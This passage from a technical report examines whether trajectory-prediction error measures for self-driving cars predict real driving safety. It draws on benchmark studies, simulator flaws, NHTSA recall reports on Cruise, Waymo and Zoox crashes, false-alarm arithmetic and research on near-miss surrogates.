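Wang and colleagues tried a shorter formula that multiplies the collision, road and progress components, and it also gave a correlation of 0.90. Adding just the road and progress components together gave the same correlation. Eight systems are too few to choose between such different formulas when they all do equally well.

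### Where error and driving agree

Displacement error is somewhat informative when the models differ a lot or the test scenes are demanding. In *Closing the Loop*, the simple motion models had by far the highest errors and the worst scores with the RBMPCC planner. With that planner, driving stayed good as long as the ADE in simulation was below about 1.3 m, and reducing it further brought little benefit.

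*DriveE2E* compared five end-to-end systems on more varied driving than nuScenes contains. Zhai and colleagues' network, which did very well on nuScenes, had the highest L2 error and drove worst. VAD had the lowest error at 0.89 m, but UniAD drove best, with a driving score of 77.6. L2 error was therefore enough to identify the worst system but not to rank VAD and UniAD correctly. This is still useful to an engineer who needs to discard weak systems before running compute-intensive simulations.

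How well prediction error tracks driving success also depends on the error measure. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) describes an experiment by Codevilla and colleagues with 45 driving models. Mean squared error had a correlation of only 0.39 with the rate of successful drives, while mean absolute error and two measures based on thresholds or categories had correlations above 0.6. Squaring lets a few large errors dominate the average, and those may not be the errors that make a drive fail.

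Comparisons within one family of models may be more dependable. Wang and colleagues cite work at Waymo in which prediction loss on recordings and closed-loop failures fell together as researchers gave one design more data and computing power. The relationship did not hold across different designs. A team that keeps its architecture and planner fixed therefore has more reason to treat a falling error as a sign of safer driving than someone comparing entries on a leaderboard.

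### Simulators have errors too

All these studies treat closed-loop results as the standard, but simulator results can also be wrong. Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026), in *Comfortably Stuck*, found that Bench2Drive's default controller sometimes ignores a system's planned steering and steers toward the next point on the route instead. In some scenarios it did this in more than half the frames. When they disabled this behavior on a ten-route subset, UniAD's driving score fell from 53.4 to 19.8, while VAD's hardly changed.

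In the same study, a car that ignores its sensors, drives at a constant 5 m/s and steers towards the route scored 48.6, within five points of both systems under the default settings. Because this car did nearly as well as two well-known systems without using its sensors, a small difference in driving score is weak evidence about safety.

Differences in the route information that systems receive can affect comparisons between displacement error and driving performance. *MAPLE* (2026) lists UniAD with an L2 error of 0.73 m and a Bench2Drive driving score of 45.8, and a version of TCP with an error of 1.70 m and a score of 59.9. TCP scored higher despite its larger error, but some of its advantage may come from better directions. It receives the position of a point on the route, while UniAD receives only a command such as "turn left".

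Across eight systems, Bench2Drive's comfort score had a correlation of 0.97 with the time a car spent standing still. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues fixed this fault by scoring comfort over the distance driven.

Newer simulators reconstruct real streets from recordings, so the camera images look much more realistic, but the traffic is often less realistic than the images. In the AlpaSim tests that *Lao Siji* (2026) reports, the system drives freely through reconstructed scenes, but the other road users replay their recorded movements, as they do in *DriveE2E*.

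The rules for assigning blame also leave out some dangers. NAVSIM and nuPlan generally don't count it against the ego vehicle when another vehicle hits it from behind. A system that brakes hard for a van that isn't there could lose a little on progress and comfort but keep a perfect collision score, even with a motorcycle close behind. Guan and colleagues recommend checking any claim against both real recordings and a simulator with reactive traffic. That would catch some of these faults, but not a rear-end collision that neither test counts.

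## Would these measures have caught the prediction errors behind real crashes?

Recall reports describe what happened on real roads, so they can be used to check these measures without a simulator. In the United States, companies file them with NHTSA when they find a safety defect, including one in driving software. In four of these reports, a company links a crash to a wrong forecast about one vehicle. None of the four includes the forecast or the recorded paths, so the results below for each measure are inferences, and the distances are illustrative.

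### A speeding car in a turning lane

On 3 June 2022, a driverless Cruise car began a left turn across oncoming traffic. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022), an oncoming car was travelling at about 40 mph (64 km/h) in a lane for buses and right turns, where the limit was 25 mph. Cruise's software predicted that this car would turn right, directly into the Cruise car's path, and braked hard. But the oncoming car left the turning lane, went straight and hit the right rear of the Cruise car. The crash injured two people, according to Claims Journal's *GM Recalls 300 Self-Driving Vehicles to Update Software After Crash*.

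The forecast was wrong both across the road and along it. Suppose it predicted that the car would turn at 32 km/h on a curve with a radius of 12 m, but the car went straight on at 64 km/h. After two seconds, the predicted and actual positions would be about 26 m apart. Displacement error would have shown this very clearly.

The speed was also some evidence against a turn. Taking that curve at 64 km/h would need a sideways acceleration of 26 metres per second squared, about three times what ordinary tyres can provide. But the driver could have braked first, and Cruise argued that it was reasonable to expect a right turn from that lane. The forecast would have passed a test of whether it obeyed the lane markings, because the driver broke the rule and the forecast did not.

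Whether minimum distance would have caught the error depends on which of the Cruise car's plans researchers use. The car braked because the forecast came too close to its original plan. But the other vehicle's real path ran into the place where the Cruise car had stopped. The forecast presumably didn't, since stopping there would otherwise have made no sense. Measured against the new plan to stop, the error was a missed intrusion.

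### A bus that stopped

On 23 March 2023, an articulated bus pulled out of a stop in San Francisco in front of another driverless Cruise car. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023) explains that the software had detected both sections of the bus before the rear section hid the front one. When the bus slowed, the software still predicted that the hidden front section would move forward and the rear section would follow. The car braked too late and hit the bus at about 10 mph (16 km/h).

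This error lay along the lane, with the bus forecast to be further ahead than it was. A short delay in braking may have been enough to cause the crash. If the bus was stationary and the car was braking at 6 metres per second squared, the car needed another 1.7 m to stop. From 30 km/h, braking 0.2 seconds earlier would have been enough. This is a rough estimate, because the recall report gives neither the car's initial speed nor its braking rate.

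Suppose the bus was travelling at 30 km/h and braked at 2 metres per second squared, while the forecast had it keeping a steady speed. Over three seconds, with a predicted position every half second, the ADE would be 3.8 m and the FDE 9 m. But the error would be only 25 cm after half a second and 1 m after a second, so a score covering only the first second would look good.

A criterion that checks only the lane would not have caught the error, because the forecast correctly placed the bus in the Cruise car's lane. Schmidt and colleagues' lane miss rate would probably have counted a miss, but only because it also measures distance along the lane.

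The predicted gap would have looked safe too, as in case D. Time to collision based on measured speed could have given a warning, because the rear section was still in view and slowing down.

### A pickup towed backwards

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was driving straight along a central turning lane, pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle. The pickup stuck out into the lane to the right, where a Waymo car was approaching from behind. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) describes how the front left of the Waymo car hit the pickup. The tow truck didn't stop, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both impacts were at low relative speed and nobody was hurt.

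Waymo said that its software might have wrongly predicted the pickup's movement, but it didn't say in which direction the prediction was off. Most likely, the software predicted that the pickup would leave the lane, either by moving in the direction it was pointing or by swinging in behind the tow truck. That would be a sideways error and a missed intrusion. The software may instead have predicted that the pickup would pull ahead faster than it did.

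A sideways error could have been small but still dangerous. If the pickup stuck out 1.2 m into a lane 3.7 m wide, a car 2 m wide in the middle of that lane would hit it. A forecast that placed the pickup just outside the lane would be off by 1.2 m, which is within the 2 m limit nuScenes uses for misses and below the half-lane threshold of 1.85 m. A lane test that used the pickup's outline would detect the error, but one that used its centre might not, because the centre could have been in the turning lane in both the forecast and reality.

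The second crash adds little evidence about how often such errors happen. Both cars ran the same software and met the same unusual vehicle, so they were likely to make the same mistake.

### A car that crept out of a driveway

The Zoox crash of 8 April 2025 in Las Vegas began with a phantom intrusion. An empty robotaxi predicted that a car creeping out of a driveway would continue into the robotaxi's lane. The journalist Shepardson reports that the robotaxi slowed and steered right, predicting that the other car would keep moving. The other car stopped and stayed in the shoulder lane, and the robotaxi then braked hard but still hit it.

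As with the Cruise left turn, the result depends on which plan the error is measured against. The forecast crossed the robotaxi's original path and the real car apparently didn't, which makes the error a phantom intrusion. The robotaxi steered right to avoid the predicted car, and the forecast left room on that new path, but the real car was in the way.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) lists two conditions that made the error worse: unjustified confidence in the prediction and a speed above 40 mph (64 km/h). At 40 mph, a car covers about 9 m every half second and needs 26 m to stop with firm braking, compared with 15 m at 30 mph. Zoox found in simulation that the problem occurred only above 40 mph, and it first resumed driverless service in areas with lower speeds.

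The software's confidence affects which response looks best. If it had given the car a 60% chance of pulling out, slowing down in the lane would have been sensible because that works whether the car pulls out or stops. If it was nearly certain the car would pull out, steering behind the car would have looked safe and taken less time. The displacement error of the most likely path is the same in both cases.

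Suppose the forecast had the driveway car pulling out from rest at 2 metres per second squared, but the car never moved. The ADE over three seconds would be 3.8 m and the FDE 9 m, the same as in the bus example, where the error was a missed intrusion. A lane criterion would have caught this error, because the car entered the robotaxi's lane in the forecast but not in reality.

| Crash | Likely error in the forecast | Displacement error | Minimum distance, compared with the truth | Lane criterion |
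|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oncoming car, 2022 | Turned instead of going straight | Very large | Missed intrusion against the new plan | Unclear, since lanes overlap in a junction |
| Bus, 2023 | Too far ahead | Small at first, then large | Missed intrusion | Nothing |
| Towed pickup, 2023 | Probably out of the lane | Possibly small | Probably a missed intrusion | Depends on outline or centre |
| Driveway car, 2025 | Into the lane | Small at first, then large | Phantom against the old plan, missed against the new one | Phantom intrusion |

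Minimum distance does best here, but the comparison is biased towards it because all four cases ended in contact, so the true gap was zero. Four cases are also a small sample. Even if a measure caught four out of four independent dangerous errors, its true catch rate could be as low as 47% at 95% confidence. It would have to catch 59 out of 59 to show a rate of at least 95% at the same confidence.

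### Later recalls

Cruise recalled its whole US fleet of 1,194 cars in 2024 because they could brake unexpectedly. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067* (2024) lists three possible causes: wrong forecasts, less precise sensing at short range, and mistaken responses to something ahead. It doesn't divide the collisions by cause, so nobody outside the company can tell how many came from wrong forecasts.

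Waymo's December 2025 recall appears to be the latest that mentions prediction. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes how a new method for predicting other road users' intentions led some cars to determine that they were blocking a school bus or another priority vehicle, so they drove on while the school bus's red lights were still flashing. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

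None of the measures would have helped much with that fault. The bus was standing still and the cars didn't hit it. The danger was to children who might have crossed the road, and a forecast of the bus's path doesn't include them. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that NHTSA is investigating whether the software update worked, because most of the violations came after it.

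Recalls in 2026 have mostly described other faults. Waymo's two in November concern closed freeway lanes and officers directing traffic. In August, the robotaxi developer Avride recalled software that could move a car sideways without leaving enough room for a vehicle in the next lane. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026) gives the cause as "inaccurate lateral maneuvers with high confidence". That resembles the Zoox case, but the phrase refers to the car's own movements rather than a forecast of another road user's.

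If perception fails to detect a person, there may also be no prediction to score. In May 2025, an electric scooter rider hit a stationary Zoox robotaxi and fell beside it. The robotaxi then started to move but didn't touch the rider. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) attributes the risk to software that could stop detecting a person lying next to the car.

### 10,094 alarms for 95 dangers

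We can learn from recall reports that a measure would have missed a crash, but not how often it would have flagged harmless errors as dangerous, because companies don't file reports on harmless errors. To study these false alarms, it helps to treat a danger criterion as a *classifier*, a rule that sorts forecast errors into dangerous and harmless.

A measure can miss a dangerous prediction error or raise a false alarm about a harmless one. These mistakes are different from missed and phantom intrusions, which are errors in the forecast. A measure that flags a dangerous phantom intrusion is therefore correct, while a lane criterion that ignores the stopping bus has missed a danger.

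Suppose a system makes a million forecasts, 100 of them with dangerous errors. A criterion catches 95% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 1% of the others.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,094 | 989,906 | 1,000,000 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms (0.94%) are real. The criterion classifies 99% of forecasts correctly, but a rule that never raised an alarm would be right 99.99% of the time, so overall accuracy is useless here.

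The general formula is

share of alarms that are real = p·c / [p·c + (1 − p)·f]

where p is the share of forecasts that are dangerous, c is the share of dangers caught and f is the false alarm rate. Raising c hardly helps. If the criterion caught all 100 dangers, the share would rise only to 0.99%. Lowering f helps a great deal:

| False alarm rate | Total alarms | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|
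| 1% | 10,094 | 0.94% |
| 0.1% | 1,095 | 8.7% |
| 0.01% | 195 | 49% |

The example also overstates how common danger is. Cruise reported one crash like the 2022 crash in more than 123,560 driverless left turns across traffic, and each turn involves many forecasts. If only one forecast in a million were dangerous, about one alarm in 10,500 would be real.

Whether these numbers are acceptable depends on what the alarm is for. For an engineer searching recordings for problems, the criterion reduces the number of forecasts to check for each danger found from 10,000 to about 106. At two minutes per alarm, checking all 10,094 alarms would take about 336 hours, which a company could manage.

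The same criterion would be useless for controlling the brakes. A car that updates its forecasts for 20 road users ten times a second makes a million forecasts in 83 minutes. The criterion would trigger two alarms a second, nearly all of them false.

One remedy is to wait until several forecasts in a row raise the alarm. But false alarms tend to come in runs, because whatever misled one forecast is usually still there a tenth of a second later. Three in a row are therefore more likely than the one in a million expected if false alarms were independent. Waiting for two more forecasts also takes 0.2 seconds, roughly the delay that could have decided the bus crash.

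The other remedy is a milder response. In the example there are about 105 false alarms for every real one, so responding to all of them makes sense only if a missed danger is more than 105 times as bad as an unnecessary response. That is easily true if the response is to lift off the accelerator, but far less clear if it is to brake at 12 metres per second squared, which one phantom lane crossing called for in Zhang and colleagues' tests.

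### 7,632 hard brakes and ten crashes

NHTSA's investigation of Cruise shows the same problem with real data. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024) reports that the agency analysed 7,632 occasions when the software braked hard. These had been selected using thresholds such as the rate of deceleration, "without regard to the appropriateness of the braking". NHTSA found that Cruise cars contributed to ten crashes, or about one for every 763 hard brakes. Four of the crashes injured a vulnerable road user, such as a cyclist or motorcyclist.

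Some of the other 7,622 probably prevented a crash, and others were unnecessary but had nobody close behind, so it would be wrong to call them all false alarms. A deceleration threshold can't separate these cases. To tell them apart, someone would have to compare each forecast with what the other road user did next and check the traffic behind.

### How to check a threshold

Most of the thresholds in earlier sections came from road geometry, an earlier paper or a round number. Engineers could instead test them against outcomes:

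1. Group the forecasts into encounters, so that 30 forecasts about one van count once.
2. For each encounter, record the value of the measure and what happened: a collision, a near miss, a hard brake or nothing.
3. Count the missed dangers and false alarms at each possible threshold.
4. Choose a threshold using some of the data, and report its error rates on the rest.

Suppose a test of minimum predicted distance covers 10,000 encounters, 20 of which were near misses, with these results:

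| Limit | Near misses caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 12 of 20 | 40 |
| 1.0 m | 17 of 20 | 300 |
| 2.0 m | 19 of 20 | 2,500 |

Raising the limit from 0.5 to 1.0 m catches five more near misses and adds 52 false alarms for each one. Raising it from 1.0 to 2.0 m catches two more and adds 1,100 false alarms for each one. These numbers are invented, but engineers could use a table like this to defend a limit of 1.0 m or argue for a different one.

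However, the choice of outcome can spoil the test. Collisions are the clearest outcome but are very rare. Hard braking is common, but a forecast can cause it. If the software predicts that a van will pull out and the car brakes for it, a criterion that flags the forecast will appear to have predicted the braking, even though the van never moved. Missed intrusions cause the opposite problem, because the car may brake too late or not at all.

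If researchers define a near miss as a time to collision below 1.5 seconds, a threshold based on time to collision will agree with that definition almost automatically. It would be better for people to judge the recordings without seeing the measure. Companies can also use moments when a safety driver took over. Avride examined its reported incidents together with records of near misses and disengagements (when the automated system stopped driving).

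A correct alarm can also look like a false one. If a car correctly predicts that a van will pull out and slows in time, the encounter counts as harmless. To correct for this, engineers have to simulate what would have happened if the car had not slowed, which again introduces the simulator's errors.

### Do near misses predict crashes?

Using near misses to judge danger is older than self-driving cars. In the 1980s, the US Federal Highway Administration published guidelines for observers who stood at junctions and counted conflicts between vehicles. Researchers call such events *surrogate safety measures* because they stand in for crashes that are too rare to study directly.

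Guo, Klauer and colleagues (2010), in *Task 3-Evaluating the Relationship Between Near-Crashes and Crashes*, compared near-crashes with crashes in data from the 100-Car study, which recorded ordinary people's driving. Factors that were common in near-crashes were generally common in crashes too, but adding near-crashes to the crash data gave consistently low estimates. The researchers concluded that near-crashes are useful when a study has too few crashes, and that because the pattern is consistent, a study can still identify the high-risk factors. The more recent *Re-evaluating the Use of Near-Crashes as Surrogates for Crashes* supports using near-crashes this way specifically for events of high and moderate severity.

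Hard braking has a weaker connection with crashes. *From Lagging to Leading* (Li, Shahane and colleagues, 2026) compared hard braking recorded through Google's Android Auto with ten years of police-reported crashes on about 100,000 road segments in California and 65,500 in Virginia. Hard braking is attractive as a measure because it showed up on 18 times as many segments as crashes did. Segments with more hard braking also had more crashes, after allowing for the type of road, the number of lanes and the presence of ramps.

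The relationship was much stronger in Virginia, with a coefficient of 0.23, than in California, where it was 0.02. If the model uses natural logarithms, doubling the rate of hard braking goes with 17% more crashes in Virginia but only 1.4% more in California. Both results are statistically significant, but even a tiny effect can be significant with this many road segments. Li and colleagues call hard braking a "reliable and substantially correlated proxy" for crash risk, which seems too strong for California.

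The braking data also came from a single recent month, while the crashes came from earlier years, so the comparison can pick up only lasting features such as road layout, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. Their example is a freeway merge in the San Francisco Bay Area that had more than 80 crashes in ten years and over 70 times the average rate of hard braking for California freeways. This is good evidence that the merge is dangerous, but it helps little in judging whether one particular hard brake nearly became a crash, which is what a threshold for forecast errors has to determine.

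Time to collision has a similar weakness. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) finds no consensus on which values indicate danger, except very low ones, and notes that many encounters with values below 1.5 seconds end safely. It concludes that surrogate measures are reliable for ranking events by severity, but not for calculating the absolute risk of a crash.

Some researchers try to calculate that risk with *extreme value theory*, which extends the pattern of the closest encounters to the point of contact. Suppose 1,000 encounters have a time to collision below one second and 100 have one below half a second. If the number falls tenfold again between half a second and zero, about ten encounters will end in a crash. But if people react more strongly as the danger grows, the true number could be far lower, and researchers can't tell from safe encounters which estimate is right.

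Li and colleagues describe two conditions that Guo and another group of colleagues proposed for a good surrogate. It should have similar causes to the crashes it stands in for, and its frequency should rise and fall with theirs. Unnecessary hard braking is a reasonable surrogate for rear-end crashes that follow phantom intrusions, because the same braking causes both. It's a poor surrogate for crashes like the one with the bus, where the car braked too little and too late. A company that judged its forecasts only by hard braking could reduce the count by making the car slower to react, but the car would then miss more intrusions.

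Most of this research is also about human drivers, and the ratio of near misses to crashes may differ for software. Cruise told NHTSA that its cars braked unexpectedly much less often than human drivers do, but NHTSA still asked for a recall.
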